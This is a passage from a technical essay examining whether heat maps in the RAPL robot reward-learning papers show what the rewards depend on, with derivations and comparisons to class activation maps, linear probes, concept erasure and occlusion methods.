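This makes the direct model's maps harder to explain. The model may have learned to use the arm because the arm's position correlated with the rankings. Or its map may have been bright over the arm from the start, and 150 rankings were too few to change it. The partial shift at 300 rankings fits either explanation. A map of the direct model before training would help distinguish them, though that map may vary. The 32-number layer is new, and if its initial weights are random, as is usual, different weights could make a different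 part of the image bright.

### Twelve images judged by eye

The figure contains only twelve overlays of maps on frames, two for each combination of the three networks and two robots. Tian and colleagues do not say how they chose the frames or whether they repeated the training with other random seeds before drawing the maps. Given how much the seed mattered in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a second direct model trained on the same 150 rankings with a different seed might have produced a different map.

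The categories also overlap. The contact region contains the tip of the gripper as well as the object, and on a 7 by 7 grid the two can fall in the same square. A viewer could interpret a bright square there as attention to either the contact region or the arm. The goal region is a coloured patch of the table, so brightness just beside it could count as either goal or background. The researchers knew which network had produced the better robot behaviour, and this may have influenced how they read unclear cases.

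A viewer's expectations can reverse the interpretation of a map. *Perception Stitching* (2024) used a different kind of heat map to compare two policies for controlling a robot. One policy's map was bright over the end-effector, which the paper interpreted as a sign that the policy was attending to a region crucial to the task. The interpretations differ because a policy has to know where the arm is to move it, while the true reward in the grouping task does not depend on the arm. Still, a viewer must already know that the gripper is irrelevant to interpret a bright spot on it as a fault.

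The researchers could have measured attention fairly easily in simulation, because the simulator has the position of every object and can mark which pixels belong to the arm, the objects, the goal and the background. They could have computed how much of each map fell on the arm, over hundreds of frames, and compared the three networks. They would have needed to allow for the arm's size, since a uniform map puts a fifth of its brightness on an arm that fills a fifth of the picture. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) includes a check of this kind for robot policies. It shows attention maps and also reports a numerical overlap between the model's attention and the places where people look. Tian and colleagues give no such number, so "slightly shifted to objects" could describe a large change or one that other frames would not show.

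Other researchers have made related pictures of learned rewards. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) includes maps for rewards learned on Atari games. *PrefMMT* (2024), which trains a transformer on preferences, plots its attention over the steps of a run. In one failed run, the attention weight rises sharply when a simulated four-legged robot flips over at step 53. This plot identifies a moment in the run, whereas the RAPL maps are meant to identify a part of the image. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, who also co-wrote the RAPL extension, test reward models more directly in *Position* (2026), comparing how three models rank videos of real robots with how people rank the same videos.

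## What a channel-averaged map measures

Each value on a channel-averaged map depends on one particular mixture of channels. The reward does not determine that mixture, so two networks that give identical rewards can have different maps. Tian and colleagues' captions describe a bright area as one that contributes a lot to the embedding, which is a broader claim than their equations support. The derivations below follow from the published equations, but the RAPL papers do not report them.

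### One dot product per grid position

The last layer computes 32 outputs at each grid position. Output $k$ is the dot product of the position's 512 channel values, $F_i$, with column $w_k$ of the weight table. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) The map averages the 32 outputs, and the average can move inside the dot product:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} w_k \cdot F_i = \bar w \cdot F_i, \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} w_k.$$

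Each of the 49 map values measures how well the features at that position match a single list of 512 numbers, the average of the layer's 32 columns. The layer's 16,384 weights affect the map only through these 512 averages.

In the earlier example with one arm position and one object position, the two columns were $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, so the map showed only channel 1. Both outputs also used channel 2, which was 0 on the arm and 3 on the object, but it had no effect on the map.

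The average of the map's 49 values is the mean of the 32 numbers in the embedding, so the map breaks that mean down exactly by position. But RAPL computes its reward by comparing whole embeddings, and a direct model that turns its embedding into a score would normally learn its own weights for each number.

The three networks in the comparison share their frozen layers, so for a given frame only $\bar w$ can make their maps differ. Training changes the weight of each channel, but that weight is the same at every position, so two positions with the same 512 values are equally bright whatever the last layer has learned. For the objects to become bright while the arm goes dark, some of the channels from ImageNet training must already respond differently to the two.

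Training can also change the embedding a lot without changing the map. For example, if training adds a vector to one column and subtracts the same vector from another, $\bar w$ does not change.

### The same reward with a different map

RAPL's reward depends on the cosine distances between embeddings, and these depend only on angles. Imagine the embeddings as arrows drawn on a sheet of paper. Turning the sheet changes where every arrow points, but the angles between them and their lengths stay the same. The same holds for a rotation $Q$ in 32 dimensions:

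$$\frac{(Qz)\cdot(Qz')}{\lVert Qz\rVert\,\lVert Qz'\rVert} = \frac{z\cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}.$$

If the cosine distances don't change, neither do the transport plan, the predicted rankings or the reward. Rotation also preserves Euclidean distance, which could be used in place of cosine distance. The rotated network has the same architecture, with last-layer weights $WQ^{\top}$ instead of $W$.

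The map does change, because the average of a vector's coordinates depends on which way the axes point. For example, in an image with two grid positions and an embedding of two numbers, the last layer's output before any rotation might be $(1, 0)$ at the arm and $(0, 1)$ at the object.

| Rotation | Output at arm | Output at object | Map value at arm | Map value at object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
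| 45° anticlockwise | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 45° clockwise | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.71 |

All three networks give the same reward, although their maps would lead a viewer to conclude that one attends only to the arm and another only to the object. Suppose that, before rotation, the expert's frame has the embedding $(0, 1)$ and the robot's frame has the embedding $(0.5, 0.5)$, the average of its two outputs. The cosine distance between the frames is 0.29, and rotating both embeddings does not change it.

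Something similar to this rotation happens by chance when training starts, even though nobody rotates a network after training it. Reversing the sign of one of the 32 outputs also preserves every angle. A new layer usually starts with random weights distributed symmetrically around zero, so any starting point is as likely as the same one with some outputs reversed. From two such starting points, Adam, the training algorithm used by Zakka and colleagues, whose setup Tian and colleagues followed, produces networks that differ only in the signs of those outputs. The two networks give the same reward but usually have different maps. There are $2^{32}$ possible combinations of signs, more than four billion.

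Reversing the sign of all 32 outputs swaps bright and dark across the whole map. Over many random starts, the arm would therefore appear brighter than the objects in RAPL's map as often as it appeared darker, however much the reward depended on either.

A channel-averaged map still carries some information. A full reversal leaves the same squares at the extremes, and a position where all 32 outputs are near zero has a map value near zero under every rotation. If RAPL's training had shrunk the outputs over the arm, most of the possible maps would show it. But a viewer cannot tell from one map whether a value near zero comes from small outputs or from larger ones that happen to cancel.

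In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) make the same objection more generally. They point out that the axes of an embedding have no predetermined meaning, so swapping or rotating them gives an equivalent embedding and should not change its explanation. They therefore explain the dot product of the image's embedding $z$ with itself, rather than any one of the embedding's numbers or their plain average. They apply this to pixels, but it also works for the grid. The value at each position becomes $G_i \cdot z$, where $G_i$ is the list of outputs there, and these values average to the squared length of the embedding. In the two-number example, this gives 0.5 at the arm and 0.5 at the object under all three rotations.

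Looking at the 32 outputs one at a time would not avoid the problem, since rotation changes each output too. Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined networks trained to give each number in the embedding a separate meaning. How well the training had separated the numbers seemed unrelated to how interpretable their individual maps were.

A simpler fix is to plot the length of $G_i$, which rotation doesn't change. In the earlier example, the outputs were $(4, 4)$ at the arm and $(4, -2)$ at the object, so their lengths are about 5.7 and 4.5. These are much closer than the values of 4 and 1 on the averaged map. A length map is closer to what the caption describes, since it measures how much each position contributes to the embedding. It still doesn't show whether the reward uses that contribution.

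### A map that adds up to the score

A direct model can have a map that adds up exactly to its score, provided that the step from embedding to score is linear. Let $v$ be the 32 weights of that step, which engineers call the head, and leave out any constant. Then

$$\hat r = v \cdot z = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} v \cdot G_i.$$

The value $v \cdot G_i$ is the contribution of position $i$. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced this method as class activation mapping in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They developed it for networks that classify photographs, and note that it also works for networks that output a quantity, as a reward model does.

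The channel-averaged map is the special case in which every entry of $v$ is 1/32. With other weights, the two maps can highlight different regions. For example, if the outputs are the same as before, $(4, 4)$ at the arm and $(4, -2)$ at the object, but the head has weights $(1, -1)$, then the arm contributes $4 - 4 = 0$ and the object contributes $4 + 2 = 6$, which average to a score of 3. All of the score comes from the object, but the averaged map shows the arm four times as bright as the object.

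Zhou and colleagues show that changing only these final weights can change which part of an image the map covers. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. The image and the feature map are the same in both cases.

How far this criticism applies to the direct model depends on how that model computes its score from its embedding, which Tian and colleagues don't explain. If the last layer has one output, averaging over outputs changes nothing, so the published map is already a class activation map. Brightness over the arm would then show that the arm region contributed to that frame's score. If the layer has 32 outputs with a head after them, the brightness might not show this. RAPL's maps have the rotation problem in both cases, so at best the figure compares a breakdown of one model's score with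 an arbitrary projection of the other's embedding.

#### If the head is not linear

A head with extra layers has no fixed weights to put in place of $v$. Suppose two numbers in the embedding, 0.5 and 0.4, track the objects' distances from the goal, and the head returns minus the larger one. Increasing the second number has no effect on the score until it passes 0.5, after which any further increase lowers the score by the same amount.

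The usual substitute is Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by how fast the score would change if the channel's values rose slightly, averaged over all positions. In this example, its map would leave out the nearer object, although the score depends on where that object is. Grad-CAM also replaces negative map values with zero, which works poorly for a reward made of penalties. A square that lowers the score, perhaps because it contains an object far from the goal, would look the same as a square with no effect.

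Grad-CAM can also highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the network's output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image classifier after cutting the connections from the lower part of its final feature map to the later layers, so that the bottom 24% of the image had no influence on the output. The classifier still worked well, with the correct label among its top five guesses 87% of the time, but Grad-CAM highlighted parts of that bottom area. They trace this to using one weight per channel for the whole image when the later layers treat different positions differently. Most of the related methods they describe also use one weight per channel. The exception is HiResCAM, which weights each position separately.

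This particular failure should not affect the robot reward models, because average pooling treats all 49 positions alike. But viewers could not have known from the heat maps that part of the highlighted area was disconnected, so the experiment is still a reason not to trust a map just because it looks reasonable.

### Bright backgrounds can cancel

Preference labels constrain only the differences between videos' scores, so even a map that adds up to the score can be misleading. Suppose a direct model scores one preferred frame and one rejected frame, and a class activation map divides the scores as follows.

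| Region | Preferred frame | Rejected frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Arm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total score | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.4 |

The background contributes 80% of the preferred frame's score and would dominate its map. But it has no effect on the predicted probability that the person prefers the first frame, which is 0.60 with or without the background's contribution.

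Such a background can also stay bright throughout training. With a linear head, each training step depends on the difference between the two videos' features, and a background that is identical in both adds nothing to that difference. It keeps the brightness it had under the random starting weights unless training changes the same channels for another reason. The bright background in the direct model's maps may therefore be left over from the start of training and unrelated to the rankings.

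Cosine distance behaves differently. Suppose two frames have embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are a cosine distance of 1 apart. If a background they share adds a third number, 3, to both, the embeddings become $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$, and the distance falls to 0.1. A shared background therefore makes all of RAPL's frame embeddings more alike, which makes it harder to predict which videos a person would consider similar. This gives RAPL's training an incentive to suppress the background that the direct model's training lacks. RAPL's maps could therefore have darker backgrounds even if the direct model had learned nothing spurious. This is a conjecture, but comparing each model's map before and after training would test it.

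The cancellation is exact only if both videos have the same number of frames and the background stays visible. In this example, each extra frame would add 6 points. An arm moving across the table hides different parts of it, so some of the background's contribution changes with the arm's position.

A better picture for preference learning would show the difference between the preferred and rejected frames. An engineer could compute a class activation map for each frame and subtract the rejected frame's map from the preferred frame's, square by square, without rescaling either map first. The 49 differences average exactly to the difference in score. The picture should use a neutral colour for zero, one colour for squares that favour the preferred frame, and another for squares that count against it. For whole videos, the engineer would add up each video's maps over all frames before subtracting.

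An object that has moved appears twice on a difference map. In the table, the objects' 0.4 could be the sum of +0.5 at their position in the preferred frame and −0.1 at the one in the rejected frame. If an object's features were the same everywhere, the two entries would cancel, and the score would not depend on its position. A pooled network can reward progress towards the goal only if the local features change along the way, for instance because the edge of the goal region comes into view.

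In most training pairs, both the arm and the objects differ, so both will show up in the map. Pairs in which only the arm or only the objects differ are easier to interpret.

### A map for RAPL's reward

RAPL has no score for a single image to break down, because its reward comes from comparing frames. But a similarity between two images can also be divided among the parts of one of them. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, did this for networks that match photographs of landmarks, faces and hotel rooms. They used the pooled features directly, but the same step works after RAPL's last layer:

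$$\cos(z, z') = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} \frac{G_i \cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}.$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the robot's frame and $z'$ is the embedding of an expert frame. Each position's share depends on how well its outputs match the expert frame as a whole. A rotation turns $G_i$ and $z'$ together, so the shares stay the same. This follows from the formula, though Stylianou and colleagues do not discuss it.

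The reward then divides in the same way. If the run has $T$ frames, each holds $1/T$ of the sand in the transport problem, and cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. The reward for frame $t$ is therefore

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{T} + \sum_{t'} \mu^{*}_{t,t'} \cos(z_t, z^{+}_{t'}).$$

Substituting the breakdown of each cosine gives a map of 49 values whose average, apart from the constant, is the reward the robot receives. Computing the map requires only the trained weights and the transport plan, which RAPL already computes.

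In the two-number example with the expert embedding $(0, 1)$, the similarity is 0.71. This map assigns all of it to the object and none to the arm, under every rotation. But if the arm's output were $(0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the similarity would rise to 1, because the frame's embedding would point in the same direction as the expert's. The arm lowers the similarity by turning the embedding away from the expert's, and the formula accounts for this in the length $\lVert z\rVert$, which affects all the shares at once. So the arm can have a share of zero on the map even if removing it would change the reward a lot.

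Stylianou and colleagues also found that the similarity between two images was spread across many numbers. In a face network, the ten most important of 512 numbers supplied less than 30% of the similarity on average across 1,000 pairs of matching images. A map that uses only the most active channels would probably miss much of the similarity in such a network.

### Coarse squares with a wide view

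If Tian and colleagues kept the image size that Zakka and colleagues used, each square of the grid covers about 2% of the image. Smoothly enlarging the grid makes the heat map look more detailed but adds no information.

Zhou and colleagues thought that a grid this coarse limited how well their maps could locate objects. When they removed some layers from one of their networks, GoogLeNet, to change its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and made a few other changes, the error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. The error in naming them rose from 11.3% to 13.2%, so better recognition does not explain the improvement in location.

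The position of a square is also a poor guide to which part of the image the network used to compute its value. The receptive field of a grid position is the area of the image that can affect its values. ResNet-18's filter sizes and step sizes give each position in the final feature map a receptive field 435 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of the image. A position in the middle of the grid can receive information from every pixel, and one in a corner can receive it from all but the last few rows and columns at the far sides. Nearby pixels usually have much more influence than distant ones, but the map does not show how much more.

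Taimeskhanov and colleagues disconnected the lowest 9 of the 14 rows (64%) in their classifier's feature map. Only the bottom 24% of the image lost its influence, because the remaining five rows could still depend on pixels far below their own squares.

This matters most for the favourable reading of RAPL's maps. Features in a square over an object can respond to a gripper beside it or to the forearm above it. If the embedding relies on those features, the reward can depend on the arm while the map is bright only on the object. The reward can also depend on the object while the map is bright only on the gripper, if features in a square over the gripper respond to the object it is pushing.

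### Attention in a transformer

The name "attention map" suggests the attention weights of a transformer. An image transformer divides the picture into patches. For each patch, it computes a set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, with one weight for every patch in the picture. It uses these weights to mix information from the patches, so changing them would generally change the output.

The reward model doesn't compute the channel-averaged map or use it to produce the reward. Unlike attention weights, the map's values can be negative and have no fixed total. The closest thing to attention weights in a ResNet-18 is the set of weights in its pooling layer, which are 1/49 for every position in every image.

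Researchers disagree about how much even real attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that used attention in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and found that very different attention weights could often lead to almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that those alternative weights had been chosen separately for each example, which a trained model could not do, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. The objection about separately chosen weights does not apply to the rotated networks, because each has one complete set of network weights that works for every image, and their rewards are exactly equal.

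### What the maps can support

RAPL's maps show only one projection of its embedding. In the published frames, the average column of its last layer matched the features around the objects and the goal better than those on the arm. A different random initialization could have reversed this pattern without changing the reward, so the maps are weak evidence that RAPL's reward ignores the arm.

The direct model's maps may be stronger evidence than RAPL's. If the model's last layer has a single output, the maps show that squares over the arm and the background added to the score of those frames. The background's contribution could still cancel whenever scores are compared, but the arm's is less likely to, because the arm is in different places in different videos. If the layer has 32 outputs, the maps are no stronger evidence than RAPL's.

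In either case, it was reasonable for Tian and colleagues to suspect the arm based on the maps, since theory already pointed to it. Anyone with the trained weights could replace the published maps with ones that add up to each model's reward, without new labels or training.

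## Linear probes: what can be read from an embedding

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a known property, such as the position of the gripper, from a frozen network's embedding. It gives a numerical result, whereas a heat map has to be interpreted by eye. If the probe predicts well on images it was not trained on, the property can be extracted from the embedding with a weighted sum. The reward may still not depend on that property, and much of the published criticism of probes concerns this limitation.

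### The method

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. They froze an image classifier and trained a separate linear model on the features of each layer, so the measurement never changed the network. For a numerical property $a$ and an embedding $z$, such a probe computes

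$$\hat a = u \cdot z + b,$$

where training chooses the weights $u$ and the constant $b$ to make $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible. The error that matters is the one on held-out images, because a probe with many weights can memorise its training set.

In ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, probes for the ImageNet class had 99% error on the raw pixels and 31% near the end of the network. The later layers cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels do, but the information is easier to extract from them, and a linear probe measures that ease. Alain and Bengio also probed a network for handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers alone lowered the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned anything.

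The "linear probe" that Tian and colleagues use to produce their heat maps does not predict any property, so there is no error rate by which to judge it.

Real probes also avoid the rotation problem of the channel-averaged map. If a rotation $Q$ changes the embedding from $z$ to $Qz$, a probe with weights $Qu$ makes the same predictions as a probe with weights $u$ made before the rotation, because $(Qu)\cdot(Qz) = u \cdot z$.

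### A probe for the grouping task

The simulator already records the joint values and object positions, so an engineer could test the reward models from the grouping task without collecting labels.

For the probe's images, the engineer should render several thousand new frames with the arm and the objects placed independently at random, on tables with several different textures. In the ranked videos, the arm and the objects move together, so a probe trained on those frames could appear to find the objects when it is only using the arm's position.

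The next step is to record the 32-number embedding of every frame and fit a separate linear regression to predict each joint value and object coordinate from it. The gripper's position is also worth predicting, since joint angles affect the picture through sines and cosines, which a weighted sum may capture poorly. For the background, a linear classifier predicts the table's texture.

The engineer then tests the probes on held-out frames. The usual measure for a regression is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The measure for the table texture is accuracy compared with chance.

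These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, so the engineer repeats the procedure on the same encoder before preference training, and on the 512 channel averages that feed the last layer. The embedding's 32 numbers are weighted sums of these averages, so with enough frames a probe on the embedding can do no better than a probe on the averages. The simulator's full description of the scene has only 18 numbers, so an embedding of 32 has enough dimensions to include the arm.

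| Result after preference training | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Arm and objects both as readable as before | Training removed neither, and the reward could depend on either |
| Objects readable, arm much less than before | Training discarded information about the arm, so a linear score has little of it to use |
| Arm readable, objects much less than before | Training discarded the objects, which strengthens the suspicion that the score follows the arm |
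| Objects unreadable even from the 512 averages | The frozen layers do not supply the positions in a usable form, whatever the labels |
| Background less readable after RAPL training only | Cosine distance may suppress a shared background, as conjectured earlier |

If the direct model's last layer has a single output, the embedding is the score itself. The probe's $R^2$ is then the squared correlation between the score and the property, which is much more informative about the reward than the $R^2$ of a probe on 32 numbers.

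### When the probe memorises

A probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a language network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, applied to each word. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict it.

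A linear probe on ELMo embeddings scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the neural network did almost as well on random tags, its accuracy on the real ones was little evidence of what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

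The held-out sentences did not expose the memorisation because they contained mostly the same words as the training sentences. The same could happen with the robot images if the test frames reused a few starting layouts from the training frames.

A robot version of the control task could assign a random number to each video. If no video appears twice, 150 triplets contain 450 videos. With one frame from each video, a linear probe on the 512 averages could fit the random numbers perfectly, because it has more weights than there are frames. A probe on the 32-number embedding would explain only about 7% of their variance on average (32 divided by 449). Memorisation is therefore a serious risk for probes on the averages but a small one for probes on the embedding.

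Other researchers agree that probes need controls but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while the control task always gives it the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, unlike for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn the random tags. The paper's probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite.

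Other papers propose replacing the single accuracy figure. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats a probe's accuracy and simplicity as a trade-off, because researchers can game either one alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the embedding, which accounts for how hard the property is to extract. These are better measures of what an embedding contains, but they do not measure how the model uses that information.

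### Readable but unused

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, $z_1 = o + a$ and $z_2 = o - a$, where $o$ measures the objects' progress and $a$ the arm's position. A linear probe can recover the arm's position exactly, because $a = (z_1 - z_2)/2$. Two direct models can share this embedding but have different final weights. If the first computes $0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$, its output is $o$, while a second that computes $0.8z_1 + 0.2z_2$ outputs $o + 0.6a$.

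| Frame | Embedding | Probe's reading of the arm | Score of first model | Score of second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects 0.2, arm 0.9 | (1.1, −0.7) | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Objects 0.2, arm 0.1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The objects are in the same place in both frames. The first model gives the two frames equal scores, while the second scores the frame with the arm further along nearly three times as high. A probe on the embedding gives the same perfect result for both models, so it cannot distinguish the good reward from the bad one.

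RAPL's reward compares whole embeddings, so it has no final weights that could ignore part of the embedding. A readable property is therefore more likely to affect the reward, but the size of its effect depends on how much it moves the embedding, which probes don't measure. If the embedding is $(o, 0.01a)$, a probe can still read the arm perfectly by multiplying the second number by 100, but the arm hardly affects the cosine distances unless $o$ is also close to zero. The engineer can measure how much the arm moves the embedding by regressing the embedding on the arm and recording the share of the embedding's variance that this explains. In this example the share is about 0.01% if $o$ and $a$ vary equally and independently.

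Language networks provide experimental evidence that encoded properties can be unnecessary. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe nevertheless identified the tense of new sentences from one network's embeddings 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would score 50%. (Their probes were small neural networks, so the linear figures might be lower.)

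Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random ones and trained the same type of network on the ordinary data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The frozen ImageNet layers of the robot reward models could also supply information that a probe detects, which is why the comparison with the encoder before preference training matters.

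Ravichander and colleagues also found irrelevant information in the embeddings of networks trained from scratch, so pretraining was not the whole explanation. They trained these networks on strings of letters, with the letter *c* inserted at random into half of the strings. The task did not depend on the inserted letter, but probes detected it well above chance. Smaller embeddings held less of this information.

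Ravichander and colleagues still defend probes as a way to find out what information an embedding makes available for later use. They add that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If no linear probe can recover the objects' positions from the direct model's embedding, a linear score computed from that embedding cannot track them. But a failed linear probe does not rule out other kinds of dependence. For example, if one number in the embedding is $x^2$, where $x$ is how far the gripper is to the right of the table's centre, and positions to the left and right are equally common, a linear probe cannot recover $x$ from that number. A score based on the number would still depend entirely on the gripper's position.

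### Erasing a property

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove that property from the embedding and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language network that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in the embedding that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

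Deleting anything from an embedding can do damage, so they also deleted equal numbers of random directions.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

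Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property from BERT's embeddings and how much erasing it harmed BERT's word predictions. The predictions depended on part of speech, since erasing it did far more damage than deleting random directions. A probe could also read the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing that information did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage as erasing the relations.

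These figures are for sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5%. Whether a property matters can therefore depend on the setting.

Later methods delete less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average embedding is the same for every class, and gives a formula that achieves this with the smallest possible change. For one numerical property, the formula reduces to

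$$z' = z - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, \hat a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)}\,(\hat a - \bar a),$$

where $\hat a$ is the prediction of the best linear probe and $\bar a$ is its average. In words, the method subtracts from each number in the embedding the part that the probe's prediction accounts for. Erasing all ten joint values this way would delete at most ten of the 32 directions in a robot embedding. That is still nearly a third, so the comparison with random directions remains necessary.

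#### Erasure when the arm and objects move together

Correlation can make this test give the wrong answer. Suppose the embedding is $(o, a)$ and the score is its first number, $o$, so the score does not depend on the arm feature $a$. Suppose also that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.9 in the frames used to fit the erasure. The formula then subtracts $0.9a$ from the first number and $a$ from the second, leaving $(o - 0.9a,\ 0)$.

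The erasure changes the score from $o$ to $o - 0.9a$. The score's correlation with the objects falls from 1 to 0.44, and an engineer would wrongly conclude from this drop that the original score depended on the arm. It is the erasure that made the score depend on the arm. Among frames with the objects in the same place, the new score determines the arm's position exactly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no properties. If the property is correlated with the task, any erasure that hides it from linear probes both across the whole data set and among examples with the same task label also destroys the linear signal for the task. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label in all four image encoders. The same happened with chest X-rays, where the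 task was to detect a collapsed lung and the erased property was the presence of a chest tube. Their variant of LEACE removes the property separately within each task label and recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE.

For the robot, the engineer can adapt this idea by subtracting the part of the arm feature that the objects predict, leaving $a - 0.9o$, and erasing only that. The embedding becomes $(o, 0.9o)$. A score that ignores the arm stays at $o$, while a score of $0.5o + 0.5a$ changes to $0.95o$, so the test now gives the right answer in both cases. In simulation, it is simpler to fit the erasure on frames where the arm and the objects are placed independently, because their correlation is then zero.

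For RAPL, the engineer would erase information about the arm from the embeddings of both the robot's and the expert's frames, recompute the reward, and compare the change with the change caused by random deletion. This tests only how the reward uses the embedding, while editing the image would also test the encoder.

### Retraining the last layer

Probes can also help locate the fault in a bad reward. The frozen encoder may not supply the right features, or the last layer may weight them badly. Last-layer retraining distinguishes these cases by refitting only the final weights on data without the spurious correlation.

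For the direct model, an engineer could collect new comparisons in which the arm's position is not correlated with the state of the objects, and refit the last layer on them. If the new score follows the true reward on held-out frames, the 512 averages contained the necessary information and the original labels led to the wrong weights. If the score still doesn't follow the true reward after refitting on plenty of comparisons, better labels are not enough, and the engineer has to train earlier layers or replace the encoder.

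In simulation, the engineer can skip the comparisons and fit a linear probe directly to $r^*$ on the 512 averages. With enough frames, the probe's held-out $R^2$ estimates how closely any linear score built on those averages could follow the true reward. This $R^2$ could be low even if every object's position is readable, because $r^*$ contains the larger of two distances. If the two distances are independent and spread evenly over the same range, the best weighted sum of them explains only 75% of the variance in the larger one. A head with extra layers could then do better on the same features.

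Robots trained on RAPL's reward usually succeeded, which suggests that the frozen averages are informative. But part of that success could come from copying the expert's arm movements. Training a probe to predict the objects' positions from the 512 averages would test more directly whether the averages are informative.

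## Occlusion, gradients and edited images

Probes and erasure work on the embedding, while changing the image also tests the encoder. The engineer measures how the reward changes by covering a patch, computing the effect of each pixel, or editing the scene. All three methods measure the reward itself, so two networks that always give the same reward also give the same result under each method. This avoids the rotation problem of the channel-averaged map.

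### Covering a patch

An occlusion map records how much the score changes when something hides each part of the image. If $x$ is a frame and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the same frame with patch $p$ covered, the value for that patch is

$$O_p(x) = \left|\,\hat r(x) - \hat r(x_{\setminus p})\,\right|.$$

The patch then moves along and the network scores the frame again, until the patch has been everywhere in the image.

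*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* used this procedure on rewards for eight Atari games. Its method, T-REX, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a network to a ranking of twelve game runs, so these rewards come from preferences, as the robot rewards do. The network takes four consecutive frames as input. The researchers moved a 3-by-3 mask in the game's background colour over each frame, one pixel at a time, and added up the changes in reward at each pixel. Before training, they had hidden the displayed score and number of lives, because a network could otherwise use the score to rank the runs.

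They drew maps for two moments in each game, the ones with the highest and lowest predicted reward, and thought the maps suggested that the networks were learning relevant features. But a sensible-looking map did not always go with a good result:

| Game | Where the maps were bright | Best ranked run | Robot player trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks, with some on the ball and paddle | 32 | 221.3 |
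| Pong | Ball, with some on the paddles | −6 | −2.0 |
| Hero | Player's character, walls, an explosion | 13,235 | 0 |
| Q*bert | Stairs, with no clear meaning | 800 | 32,345.8 |

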